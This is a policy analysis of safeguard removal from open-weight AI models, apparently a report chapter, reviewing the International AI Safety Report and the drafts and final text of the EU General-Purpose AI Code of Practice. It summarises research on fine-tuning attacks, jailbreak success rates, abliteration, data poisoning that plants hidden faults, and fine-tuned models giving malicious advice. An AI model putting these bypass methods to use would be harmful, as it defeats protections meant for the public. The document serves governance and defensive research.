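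The update's evidence of actual harm is stronger than NTIA's. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to sources including the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. People have also fine-tuned many other open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. In one experiment cited in the update, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Someone who alters a model for one bad purpose may therefore end up with, and share, a model that misbehaves more generally.

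### Half the time in ten attempts

In the update's list of highlights, Bengio and colleagues write that sophisticated attackers can still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. These attackers wrote prompts and did not change any weights, so the figure does not measure safeguard removal.

The number comes from a chart of success rates that AI developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, each tested shortly after release. The chart's data come from a document Anthropic published about its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, which draws on a public competition run by Zou and colleagues. Competitors found more than 60,000 prompts that made models break their developers' rules. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues extend the chart to August 2025 and describe the success rate as falling but still "relatively high".

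The fall is good news for closed models, where each attempt passes through the company's servers and a run of suspicious requests can get the attacker's account closed. It matters much less for open-weight models. The altered Llama 2 that Lermen and colleagues made in 2023 rarely refused anything, so its users rarely needed a second attempt.

The update also reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can give a model a hidden fault. This figure concerns people who tamper with the data before the developer trains the model, so it isn't about removing safeguards either.

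### What the 2026 edition says about removal

In the 2026 edition's section on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues write that a malicious user can fine-tune the model to perform better at a harmful task, delete the code that blocks harmful uses, or undo the safety training. This is clearer than NTIA's account, which did not separate filters from refusal training.

The 2026 edition also cites better evidence than NTIA did. NTIA's endnotes contained one paper that directly showed someone removing refusal training from an open-weight model. The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition has nine references on removing or weakening safety training, none marked with the asterisk that the series uses for work from AI companies. They include *Badllama 3*, the experiment by Lermen and colleagues, the work of Zhan and colleagues on GPT-4, and a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues. According to *A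 Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Qi's team weakened models' safety training with a few harmful examples, and sometimes with harmless data alone. Elsewhere the edition cites Yang and colleagues, who needed roughly 100 examples for an attack they called "shadow alignment".

Some of the other citations match their claims less closely. The chapter on technical safeguards cites twelve references for a statement that "simple model modifications" can defeat safeguards. Seven are about fine-tuning, tampering or unlearning, but the other five are about the behaviour of AI agents or how to monitor users. The report also cites two references for the claim that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining on harmful examples. One of them, *Attack via Overfitting: 10-Shot Benign Fine-Tuning to Jailbreak LLMs* by Xie and colleagues, is about retraining on ten harmless examples.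 It supports a more worrying claim, because a website or company that screens fine-tuning data for harmful material would find nothing.

Bengio and colleagues write that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, which leaves highly motivated attackers as the main concern. This is true of users who would have to remove the safeguards themselves, but it plays down the risk from users who download a model that someone else has altered. The November update had already noted how many of these altered models there are.

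On recalling released models, the 2026 edition repeats the 2025 wording about a "wholesale rollback" almost exactly, but adds that websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. It describes this as a "significant barrier to many casual malicious users", though determined people can still get copies elsewhere. The idea is plausible, but the only source cited for it is the Hugging Face page of a single model, gpt-4chan, which can't show how many people gave up looking for a copy.

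The overall judgement changed between November and February, but not all in one direction. The earlier word, "immature", suggests that the techniques may improve with time. The 2026 edition instead refers to "fundamental limitations" on how thoroughly open-weight models can be safeguarded, which suggests that some of the problem will remain. Two of the three sources for that claim date from 2023, so it reflects a change of emphasis more than a new discovery. The 2026 section on open weights omits the figure of fewer than 100 examples. It instead describes the real-world efficacy of these defences as a "key evidence gap" and, more hopefully, reports that major developers are starting to use them.

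OpenAI's gpt-oss is the example given for the hopeful statement. According to the 2026 edition, OpenAI used some of these techniques and reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of the model did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability. That result reflects what the model could do and does not show that any safeguard held, since OpenAI's team had already removed the refusals. A more capable model with the same safeguards might have crossed the threshold.

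### The evidence for filtering training data

Of the technical defences in the 2026 edition, filtering the training data has the best support. Bengio and colleagues write that it is ten times as effective as defences applied later at preventing adversarial fine-tuning, though it may also reduce useful abilities. This loosely describes the result of a study by O'Brien and colleagues. They found that models trained on filtered data could undergo ten times as much fine-tuning before regaining the missing knowledge, but filtering doesn't prevent anyone from fine-tuning a model.

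O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to draw up a list of telltale terms from some 24,000 biology papers. Software then checked every training document against the list and passed the more than 90 per cent that contained fewer than two of the terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored about half of them. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training, so its computing requirements are not a good reason for a developer to avoid it.

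The models had 6.9 billion weights each and were trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The team measured their knowledge of hazardous biology with a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46 per cent, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also ran a harder version that never presented the options side by side.

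The researchers attacked their own filtered models by training them on roughly 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, more than in any comparable study they knew of. The filtered models still scored lower on a test of the subject than an unfiltered one. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so getting the data is probably a bigger obstacle than getting the computing power. The test and the collection of papers used in the attack cost over $200,000 to produce, and those papers were chosen to be fairly harmless. A collection of dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

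Filtering leaves a gap when someone puts hazardous information in the prompt. "Circuit breaking", a form of training that scrambles the way a model processes harmful material, partly fills that gap. When the researchers gave models 1,000 questions, each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well but the circuit-broken models did not. Using both defences together gave the widest protection, though not against an attacker who also fine-tuned the model.

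O'Brien and colleagues argue in partial defence that an attacker who can find the right document to give the model can also read it, so the model may not add much. This is a fair argument when one document contains the whole answer, but it is less convincing when a person has found twenty papers and needs help understanding them.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list further limits of filtering: the cost of processing very large datasets, filtering mistakes, and the many languages on the Internet. Whether a document is harmful can also depend on who is reading it and why. Their earlier November update argued that developers are unlikely to filter out programming skill, which is useful for cyberattacks, because customers value it.

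The same edition mentions training methods meant to make a finished model resist harmful fine-tuning, and concludes that researchers have struggled to make them robust. One method it cites is TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to use, and because two outside teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency. They also trained models on false information about biological threats, expecting this to work better than leaving the subject out, but found no convincing benefit.

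### Measures outside the weights

The November update and the 2026 edition both present defence in depth, the use of several safeguards at once, as the answer to imperfect safeguards. The update illustrates this with slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers the holes in the one before it. The slices represent safety training, filters and other controls at the point of use, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm.

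When a malicious actor runs an open-weight model, most of the middle layers of this stack no longer apply. The remaining protections are any safeguards built into the weights, some tracing of publicly circulating models, and society's defences. The strategy is therefore weakest for the models whose individual safeguards are easiest to remove.

Bengio and colleagues do list some measures that could help:

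- Developers can give auditors full access before release, or release a model in stages to progressively larger groups. This may reveal faults while few people have the model. But if an early group receives the weights themselves, any member can leak them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.
- Websites that host models can write terms of service under which they remove versions altered for harmful purposes. These terms don't reach private copies or less scrupulous sites.
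- Companies that build products on a model can report incidents and respond to them, which helps only with incidents they can see.
- Researchers can trace altered models, either through a hidden pattern that the developer puts in the weights or by working out which model someone fine-tuned to make another. Changing the weights can destroy some of these marks. The November update adds that tracing on a large scale could expose legitimate users to surveillance.

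Resilience, the last layer of defence, works equally well whether an attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or none. The 2026 edition describes companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA and check who their customers are, and hospitals that stockpile vaccines. Organisations can defend against cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login, dividing up their networks and keeping backups offline. NTIA had reached a similar conclusion from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about controlling materials, and both men have since contributed to the international report.

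Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on how well such measures work against AI-assisted attacks as sparse, and the efforts so far as uneven and largely untested. Funding is also small compared with private investment in generative AI, which came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for projects to protect societal systems. AI can also help defenders, for example by finding software flaws to fix, but attackers can use the same tool. In biosecurity, one study cited in the edition suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

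The edition also points out that a stolen closed model becomes something like an open-weight one. The thief, unconcerned about reputation or the law, could remove the safeguards from a model more capable than any its developer would have published. The writers knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They report that some security improvements would be fairly quick, but others, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years.

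### Benefits and marginal risk

According to the 2026 edition, most of the world can study or adapt a leading model only if somebody else publishes the weights, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers have fine-tuned open-weight models for languages that large companies neglect, including Irish, and for work such as drafting legal documents and taking medical notes. A hospital or law firm can run these models on its own machines to keep its data private. Open weights also let more people look for flaws, though Bengio and colleagues add that this doesn't guarantee anyone will find them. For models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, they think these benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

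That condition is getting harder to meet, because open-weight models are catching up. The 2026 edition puts the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models, although the caption to the accompanying chart says "approximately one year". The estimate is based on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from 39 benchmarks. NTIA called this lag the policymaking runway. A year is longer than the eight months that Stability AI had suggested to NTIA for Llama 2, but the November update found that the gap had been shrinking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) puts it at only several months.

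The later edition of the International AI Safety Report sounds less confident about marginal risk than the January 2025 edition. The earlier edition described a high-level consensus on marginal risk, while the later one calls it "one approach" and says it is complex in practice. A model's effect on risk once people are using it is hard to estimate because it depends so much on the circumstances. Like Tse and colleagues, the later edition warns that small increases in risk can add up. It cites a workshop paper on which baseline to use and a paper on how to price long-term AI risk, so the warning rests on reasoning rather than on any measured build-up of harm. The two editions are compatible, since people can agree that marginal risk is the right thing to ask about and still be unable to measure it.

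The International AI Safety Report sets out two positions on the main policy question, how to regulate open-weight models, and endorses neither. Some people want these models to meet special requirements, such as stricter testing before release, while others want to exempt them from duties such as reporting to regulators. The report also says it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone other than the developer has altered the model.

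### One recommendation, addressed to developers

The 2026 section on open weights appears to give developers direct advice. To avoid catastrophic harm, Bengio and colleagues write, developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". They should use the existing methods for closed models and then do additional testing, because bad actors can fine-tune a model to remove its protections. This advice may be compatible with the rule against policy recommendations because it addresses companies and doesn't ask any government to act. It goes further than NTIA did, since NTIA never specified that testers should first remove a model's refusals.

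It also calls for something that most developers were not visibly doing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing models with their safeguards removed, includes a review of what the main open-weight developers had disclosed by July 2025. Meta generally published no figures on the dangerous abilities of its Llama models. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 had a brief safety evaluation covering subjects such as crime, fraud and privacy, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss came a month later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers ran tests that they did not publish.

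The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. It also says that some models might enable acute misuse if released with open weights, even with safeguards. Neither document specifies how much fine-tuning testers should do or what result should stop a release.

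## The drafts of the EU Code of Practice, November 2024 to March 2025

While Yoshua Bengio was chairing the International AI Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations, he was also helping to write the EU's Code of Practice. The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, gives developers of general-purpose AI models legal duties, and they can sign and follow the Code to show how they meet them. The Code therefore had to specify what a company that publishes its model's weights should do about the people who will remove the safeguards.

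### Who wrote the drafts

The European Commission published its *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024 and its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in December. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025 but appeared on 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, which the Commission published. The Commission's AI Office chose them for their expertise and lack of financial interests, and they led four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, and another, under Marietje Schaake, handled companies' internal governance. Safeguard removal mainly concerned the other two, Matthias Samwald's group on assessing systemic risk and Bengio's group on technical ways to reduce it.

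According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part in the process. A consultation before the drafting began drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held workshops for providers, the companies that put models on the market, and met representatives of EU governments and the European Parliament.

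In the second and third drafts, the chairs added notes on what they had changed and, in many cases, why. The notes show which arguments persuaded the chairs, but they attribute comments to broad groups such as "providers" or "stakeholders" rather than to named organisations.

The safety measures apply only to models with systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so most of the small open-weight models that people alter at home are not covered. The chairs assumed that the measures would apply to only a few models and companies.

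They also renumbered the measures each time. These are the ones that bear most on safeguard removal:

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | 6.3.3 | 3.4.3, 8.1 | II.3.2, Appendix 1.4 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 10.4, 10.5 | 10.4, 10.5 | II.4.6, II.4.7, II.4.11 |
| Safety mitigations | 12.1, 12.3 | 4.3, 11.1, 11.2 | II.1.2, II.6.1, II.6.2 |
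| Staged release | none | 13.3 | II.5.3 |
| Monitoring after release | 11.4 | 6.5, 10.12 | II.4.14 |
| Withdrawing a model | 14.1 | 13.1 | II.1.2, II.5.2 |

### Removal as a source of risk

In section 6.3.3 of the first draft, the chairs listed circumstances, apart from a model's abilities and tendencies, that can make it more dangerous. The first is "Potential to remove guardrails". Separate entries cover how a company releases its model and theft of the weights.

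The chairs classed the removal of safeguards as a source of systemic risk, not as a systemic risk in itself. The systemic risks were outcomes such as large-scale cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. This is sensible because removing refusals from a model that lacks dangerous capabilities adds little danger.

The second draft kept the phrase but was inconsistent about whether companies had to consider it. Signatories "commit to considering" every source on the list when they analyse risks under section 3.4, but Measure 8.1 says only that they "may consider" them. A company could have cited Measure 8.1 to justify leaving removal out of its analysis.

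In the third draft the chairs moved the list of sources of risk to Appendix 1.4 and made it compulsory; it had been optional. Measure II.3.2 requires a company to write at least one scenario for each risk it has selected, describing how the harm could come about, and to draw at least on the sources in the appendix. The company must also take account of foreseeable misuse, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful". The chairs added this measure after stakeholders asked for a clearer process, but they did not explain why they made the list compulsory.

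The word "potential" did not specify how likely the removal of safeguards is. Removal is close to certain for a popular open-weight model, while for a closed model it depends on someone stealing the weights or abusing a fine-tuning service.

A company's risk figures could depend heavily on whether it estimated the chance that someone would remove a model's safeguards or assumed that someone would. Measure II.4.1 of the third draft called for quantitative estimates of risk where possible, such as a percentage likelihood of causing a certain loss in euros. If a model could cause harm only after someone removed its refusals, a company that put the chance of removal at 10 per cent would report a tenth of the expected loss it would report if it assumed removal. The AI Office could have challenged such a figure because estimates had to be rigorous, but the measure did not rule it out.

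### Testing without the refusals

In their rules on testing, the chairs came closest to assuming that safeguards would be removed. Sub-Measure 10.4 of the first draft called for the best available elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do), including fine-tuning. Sub-Measure 10.5 called for tests in a setting where "the model's maximum potential to pose systemic risks is revealed".

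In Measure 10.4 of the second draft, the chairs added "the ability to disable safeguards" to the methods testers could use. They also suggested testing "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions without learning to refuse. Testers were to have enough time and money to check the results for refusals that made a model seem less capable than it was. NTIA had left open whether testers should disable a model's refusals.

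The chairs also tried to specify how much effort testing should involve. For the most severe risks, the second draft asked companies to put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading research projects outside safety. A provisional target was 75 per cent of the engineering hours spent on the largest such project. The chairs dropped this from the third draft, saying it did not suit the size and structure of many companies and would not have been sufficient anyway. Its Measure II.4.11 instead required that testers have, as necessary, access to the model without safeguards and the ability to fine-tune it. The measure gave 20 business days as an example of sufficient time for most tests.

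Measure II.4.6 of the third draft has two aims that conflict for open-weight models. Testers should find "the upper limit of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities", but also match what realistic attackers could get out of the model. The chairs explained that some attackers would not be able to draw out all of a model's capabilities. That is reasonable for a closed model, where each attacker has to rely on his own skill, but the relevant attacker for an open-weight model is the most capable one who is willing to share an altered version.

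The third draft also weakened a reporting requirement. Measure 5.2 of the second draft required a company's report on each model to compare the model's risk with and without its safeguards, and the indicator called for this comparison for every risk identified. Measure II.8.3 of the third draft requires the comparison only "as appropriate". The chairs said commenters had pointed out that it may not be appropriate to remove some protections, such as alignment techniques built into a model's initial training.

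The comment is fair when a company has filtered hazardous documents out of its training data, because the company can't produce the unprotected version without training another model. But the chairs could have kept the compulsory comparison for safeguards that an outsider can easily remove, such as refusal training.

### No requirement to withstand fine-tuning

None of the three drafts' measures on safety mitigations required safeguards to withstand fine-tuning, and none required them to withstand jailbreaks.

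The first draft mentions changes to a model's behaviour, safeguards placed around it, and tools that help other people defend themselves. In Measure 11.1 of the second draft, the chairs expanded this to six options that companies were "encouraged to consider", including filtering the training data, filtering prompts and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Measure II.6.1 of the third draft is firmer, since it says companies "shall" implement mitigations as necessary to reduce risk to an acceptable level. But it still lets companies choose the mitigations, and its examples include both model-level and system-level safeguards without saying which ones still work after the weights are released.

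A company that plans to publish a model capable of helping with a serious cyberattack might train it to refuse such requests and supply a filter with the download. Both safeguards are on the list, but a user could disable them in an afternoon.

But the company would not automatically have complied. Measure II.1.2 requires it to describe the conditions under which its mitigations "can be reasonably foreseen to fail", and to leave enough safety margin for uncertainty about how well they work. Commitment II.4 requires it to consider the mitigations' "effectiveness and robustness" in its risk analysis. An honest company would have to write that its refusal training fails when someone fine-tunes the weights. If it had already classed help with such attacks as unacceptable, Measure II.5.2 would then require it to add better protection or keep the model off the market.

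Someone who wanted companies to treat the removal of safeguards as certain could find support in the third draft, but only by combining several measures. Each step also depends on the company's judgement, because the company decides which level of risk is unacceptable, how robust its safeguards are and how wide the safety margin should be. A direct requirement to test safeguards against fine-tuning would have left companies less room to be optimistic about how well they hold up.

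The chairs did explain why they avoided prescribing particular safeguards. When some commenters on the first draft asked for more detail about which ones companies needed, the chairs replied in the second draft that the field had few solutions known to work, and that a fixed list could become outdated or even harmful. This is a good reason not to require refusal training or any other particular technique, but it doesn't justify leaving out a test of durability, which a company could pass with any technique. The chairs' notes on safety mitigations do not mention durability.

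A practical difficulty may have played a part. Enough fine-tuning can remove any known safeguard, so a strict requirement that safeguards withstand it would have effectively banned publishing the weights of any model that was dangerous without its refusals. A requirement to measure and report how much fine-tuning a safeguard survives would not have had that effect.

### Allowances for open release

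The chairs said in all three drafts that the rules should take account of how a company releases its models, but their wording changed. In the first draft, they wrote that measures might be "more or less specific and stringent" for some distribution strategies, with open-sourcing as the example. This allowed for either stricter or looser rules on open release. In the second draft, they wrote that commitments might need to reflect "the different tools providers have available" when weights are freely released. This suggests leniency, because a company that publishes its weights has fewer tools. The chairs kept that sentence in the third draft and gave no reason for changing the first draft's wording.

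An uncontroversial allowance lets companies stop protecting their weights from theft once they decide to publish them, because anyone can download published weights for free.

The second draft set a provisional target for large companies to spend 10 per cent of their research staff's hours on exploratory safety research, meaning the search for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The target was zero for small companies, and also for any company that released only open-source models, whatever its size. The chairs said that they had tried to suit the rules to open-source releases and spare small companies paperwork. The zero target is harder to defend for large open-source developers than for small companies, which have less money, because a large company that can't take its models back has more reason than most to look for unexpected dangers before it publishes them.

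The chairs removed the indicator from the third draft because companies could have met the number without doing useful work. This also removed the exemption. Measure II.4.9 then applied to both open and closed developers, in proportion to their size.

In contrast, the second draft's Measure 13.3, on staged release, included "starting with a closed release before any open release" among its practices. Measure II.5.3 of the third draft would have required companies to make their best efforts to release in stages where this was necessary to keep the risk acceptable, and it again gave a closed release as an example. A company could use the closed period to find and fix jailbreaks, but it would learn less about what people will do after removing the safeguards. The staged release that Anthony Barrett had proposed to NTIA had the same weakness.

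The sharpest disagreement in the chairs' notes was over testing by outsiders before release. Providers said few qualified testers existed and feared that compulsory testing would become a system of prior approval, while other commenters wanted testing to be mandatory. In Measure 16.1 of the second draft, the chairs required outside testing for a given risk only if the provider lacked the expertise to assess that risk, or could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of similar models already on the EU market.

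This resembles NTIA's test of marginal risk, but the chairs gave "differences in implemented mitigations" as one reason a new model might add risk. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that is only as capable as a closed model already on sale. The closed model's owner screens prompts and bans abusive users, but nobody can do that for downloaded copies of the open model. On a natural reading of Measure 16.1, the company would have to bring in outside testers even though its model had no new abilities. The third draft has a broader rule, requiring outside assessment "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe".

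### Duties after release

In the first draft, the chairs wrote some duties as if every company could control its model after release. Under Sub-Measure 14.1, companies would have had to say when an existing model would be "removed from deployment or deleted", but the developer of an open-weight model can delete only its own copy.

The chairs knew they had not solved this, and asked commenters how open-weight developers could monitor released models without major side effects for users, and how they should respond to serious incidents. In the meantime, Sub-Measure 11.4 suggested that developers could check whether users were following the licence, look for evidence of how people used the model, and read research about the model.

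In the second draft, Measure 13.1 required a plan for withdrawing a model only "where not openly released". With this exception, the chairs conceded that nobody can recall published weights. The exception is important, but they did not explain it. Their note on that part of the draft describes two major changes made in response to feedback, and the exception is not one of them.

The second draft also made other duties heavier. Under Measure 10.5, a company that published its model but did not build products with it had to use its licence to require other companies to test the model in their products. Those tests had to be as rigorous as the company's own, allowing for the other companies' resources. Under Measure 10.12, a company that could not get enough information in other ways had to use and enforce licences obliging users to share evidence of systemic risk, although sharing was voluntary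 for private individuals. A provisional indicator set a target of useful reports on the gravest risks from half of all licensees.

The objection that open-weight developers can't meet such duties is strong here. A developer could negotiate reports from a few large business customers, but it doesn't know who most of its users are and could not collect reports from half of them. A firm putting an open-weight model into a homework app is also poorly placed to test whether the model helps with biological weapons. Someone who removes the refusals in order to commit a crime will not report having done so.

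In the third draft, the chairs dropped the requirement to gather information through licences and let companies choose methods that suited them. Measure II.4.14 lists ten monitoring methods, and where these don't yield enough information, a company must make its best efforts to get it from licensees and users. In their notes, the chairs present the change as flexibility and do not say who had asked for it.

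The objection is weaker against the monitoring that remained. Measure II.4.14 suggests looking for the model in software repositories and known malware, and watching public forums for new kinds of use. A developer of open-weight models can do all of this. It can't see what happens on a private machine, but it can search Hugging Face for "uncensored" versions of its model, download the popular ones and test what they will do. The measure also calls for companies to collect information about breaches of their terms of use and any serious incidents that follow.

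The chairs went too far in removing one duty on open-source developers. Measure 6.5 of the second draft let companies stop assessing a model once they had retired it, but required open-source developers to continue with appropriate monitoring. The chairs dropped this requirement in the third draft because it "seemed hard to implement especially for open-weights models" and was not the best use of resources. Yet the requirement made sense, because people can no longer use a closed model after a company retires it, whereas copies of an open-weight model keep running. Occasional checks on the best-known altered versions would not have been hard.

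The third draft also contains a contradiction about recall. Measure II.1.2, on planning how to stop offering a model, repeats the exception for openly released models. Measure II.5.2 has no such exception. If the risk from a model already on the market proves unacceptable, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall it, or "otherwise address the systemic risks". Two months earlier, Bengio's own International AI Safety Report had said that published weights could not be fully recalled.

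An open-weight developer would therefore have to rely on the last option, for example by publishing a corrected version or giving other people tools to defend themselves. Measure II.5.2 then requires the developer to analyse the risk again before continuing to offer the model, but it does not specify what should happen if the copies people already hold still pose an unacceptable risk, so nearly all the useful decisions about an open-weight model come before release.

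Incidents raise the same problem. Under Commitment 17 of the second draft, a company reporting a serious incident should identify the prompts involved and any "circumvention of safeguards" that contributed. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of the prompts, but may say so in its report. Measure II.6.3 of the third draft tells companies to respond to serious incidents with stronger mitigations, which again would reach only new downloads. The chairs dropped an earlier duty to plan corrective measures in advance, after commenters said that real incidents were too complex. Neither measure resolves the question, raised in the first draft, of how an open-weight developer should respond.

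### People who alter a model

The chairs said less about the people who modify models. They wrote in all three drafts that someone who modifies a model should have duties only for the modification. This limit is meant to protect, for example, a business that fine-tunes a large model for customer service and could not assess the whole model. But if the modification removes the model's refusals, the modification itself is the dangerous part.

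Measure II.4.2 of the third draft lets a company that signs the Code reuse the risk analysis of an existing "safe originator model" when it makes a new version, such as a fine-tuned or compressed one. The company can't reuse the analysis if its changes were meant to "remove or weaken safety and security mitigations", or would foreseeably have that effect. An abliterated model would therefore need its own analysis. The chairs worried that a loose definition would create a large loophole, and asked for critical comments.

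The drafts required that an originator model not have been shown to have "material safety or security flaws", but they left unclear whether refusals that anyone can remove in minutes count as such a flaw. If they do, no current open-weight model would qualify. If they don't, a company could rely on a safety analysis of a model whose safeguards were about to be removed.

The measure binds only companies that sign the Code, and the anonymous users who post uncensored models are unlikely to sign it. It was up to the European Commission to clarify whether those users have duties under the AI Act itself. In its announcement of the draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the Commission promised guidance on how far the rules apply to people who modify or fine-tune a model, and on the exemption for open-source models.

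## The final EU Code and the duties of open-weight providers

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the final Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Unlike the drafts, it requires the most capable models to have safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. But the Code is only a voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act, so its requirements for a company that publishes weights depend first on the Act.

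### The open-source exemption

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

A provider of a free and open-source model only has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, give two reasons for this, neither of which concerns safety. Open models help research and economic growth, and a developer who publishes the weights and explains how to use the model is already being transparent.

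The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model without paying. Licences that allow only research use, or that require companies with many users to get separate permission, don't qualify. A provider may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. It is less clear whether a provider may forbid removing the safeguards, because the European Commission describes the right to modify a model as free of payment "or other restrictions". A provider that added such a term might lose the exemption and would gain little, since someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to obey a software licence.

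The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk. The provider then has all the duties in Articles 53, 54 and 55, just as the provider of a closed model would. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

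### Which models carry systemic risk

Under the AI Act, a model carries systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

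The provider can argue, if it supplies the evidence, that its model is less capable than the presumption suggests, but not that its safeguards make the model safe. The European Commission treats existing or planned safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk and as "not suitable grounds" for avoiding the classification. President Biden's executive order had similarly disregarded safeguards, which is the right approach for open weights.

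Providers can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The guidelines give this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. One of their examples has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, or about 1/27 of the 10^25 threshold. A dense model trained on the same amount of data would need about 46 billion parameters to reach the threshold.

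A company that trains a small model to imitate a large one doesn't have to count the operations used to train the large one. The small model may therefore be more capable than one would expect from its count, and Article 55 would apply only if the Commission designated the model or the provider accepted that the model's abilities were among the most advanced.

### Safeguards that withstand fine-tuning

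Measure 5.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A company must consider how it will release the model when choosing these mitigations. Robustness is compulsory for companies that sign the Code, because the requirement is introduced by the word "including", which the chapter's glossary defines as marking the minimum a company must do.

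In the European Commission's text, "sufficiently" depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, not on a set number of fine-tuning steps or sum of money. A model that could do little harm without its refusals therefore needs little protection. This approach avoids a strict test of durability, which no known safeguard could pass, but it also means two companies could set very different standards for similar models.

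Companies must also test their safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires these tests to cover adversarial pressure, again with fine-tuning attacks as an example, and to be more thorough the more the company relies on the safeguards. A company that justifies a release by its refusal training therefore has to attack that training thoroughly, while one that shows its model couldn't cause serious harm even without refusals has much less to test. The testers must also consider whether people have disabled the safeguards before, which they can usually find out for an earlier model in the same family by searching Hugging Face.

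Because fine-tuning undoes refusal training so cheaply, such training can't meet this standard for a dangerous model with public weights.

Measure 5.1 gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking only as examples, joined by "or", so a company might test jailbreaks alone and claim to have covered adversarial pressure. That would be hard to defend for an open-weight model, because the measure also ties the safeguards to the method of release. The general wording does have the advantage of covering abliteration, which isn't fine-tuning.

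The chairs kept the removal of safeguards on their list of risk sources, now in Appendix 1.3.3, but changed "potential to remove guardrails" to "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". The new phrase describes a property of the model that a company can measure. The list has separate entries for "release and distribution strategies" and for theft of the model.

The third draft required companies to draw on this list when they wrote scenarios of how harm could occur. Measure 2.2 of the final text is looser and requires only "appropriate" scenarios. Companies must, however, consider the listed sources when they look for risks beyond the four they must always assess under the Code: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

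### What a company has to show before publishing

A company must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, which under the guidelines includes the first upload to a public repository. The company then explains its decision in a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office.

The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must describe each safeguard's limitations and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The third draft required companies to make a similar comparison only "as appropriate", but the chairs removed that qualification from the final text.

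Companies must also leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". For a popular open-weight model, that should mean assuming that someone will remove its refusals.

The final Code's testing rules follow the approach the chairs developed in the drafts. Testers need appropriate access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering help to find refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. They must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the company's scenarios. Like the drafts, the final testing rules don't address the sharing of altered models.

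Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Measure 4.1, it must already have defined the levels of ability at which the risk changes and decided which safeguards each level requires. It then tests a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

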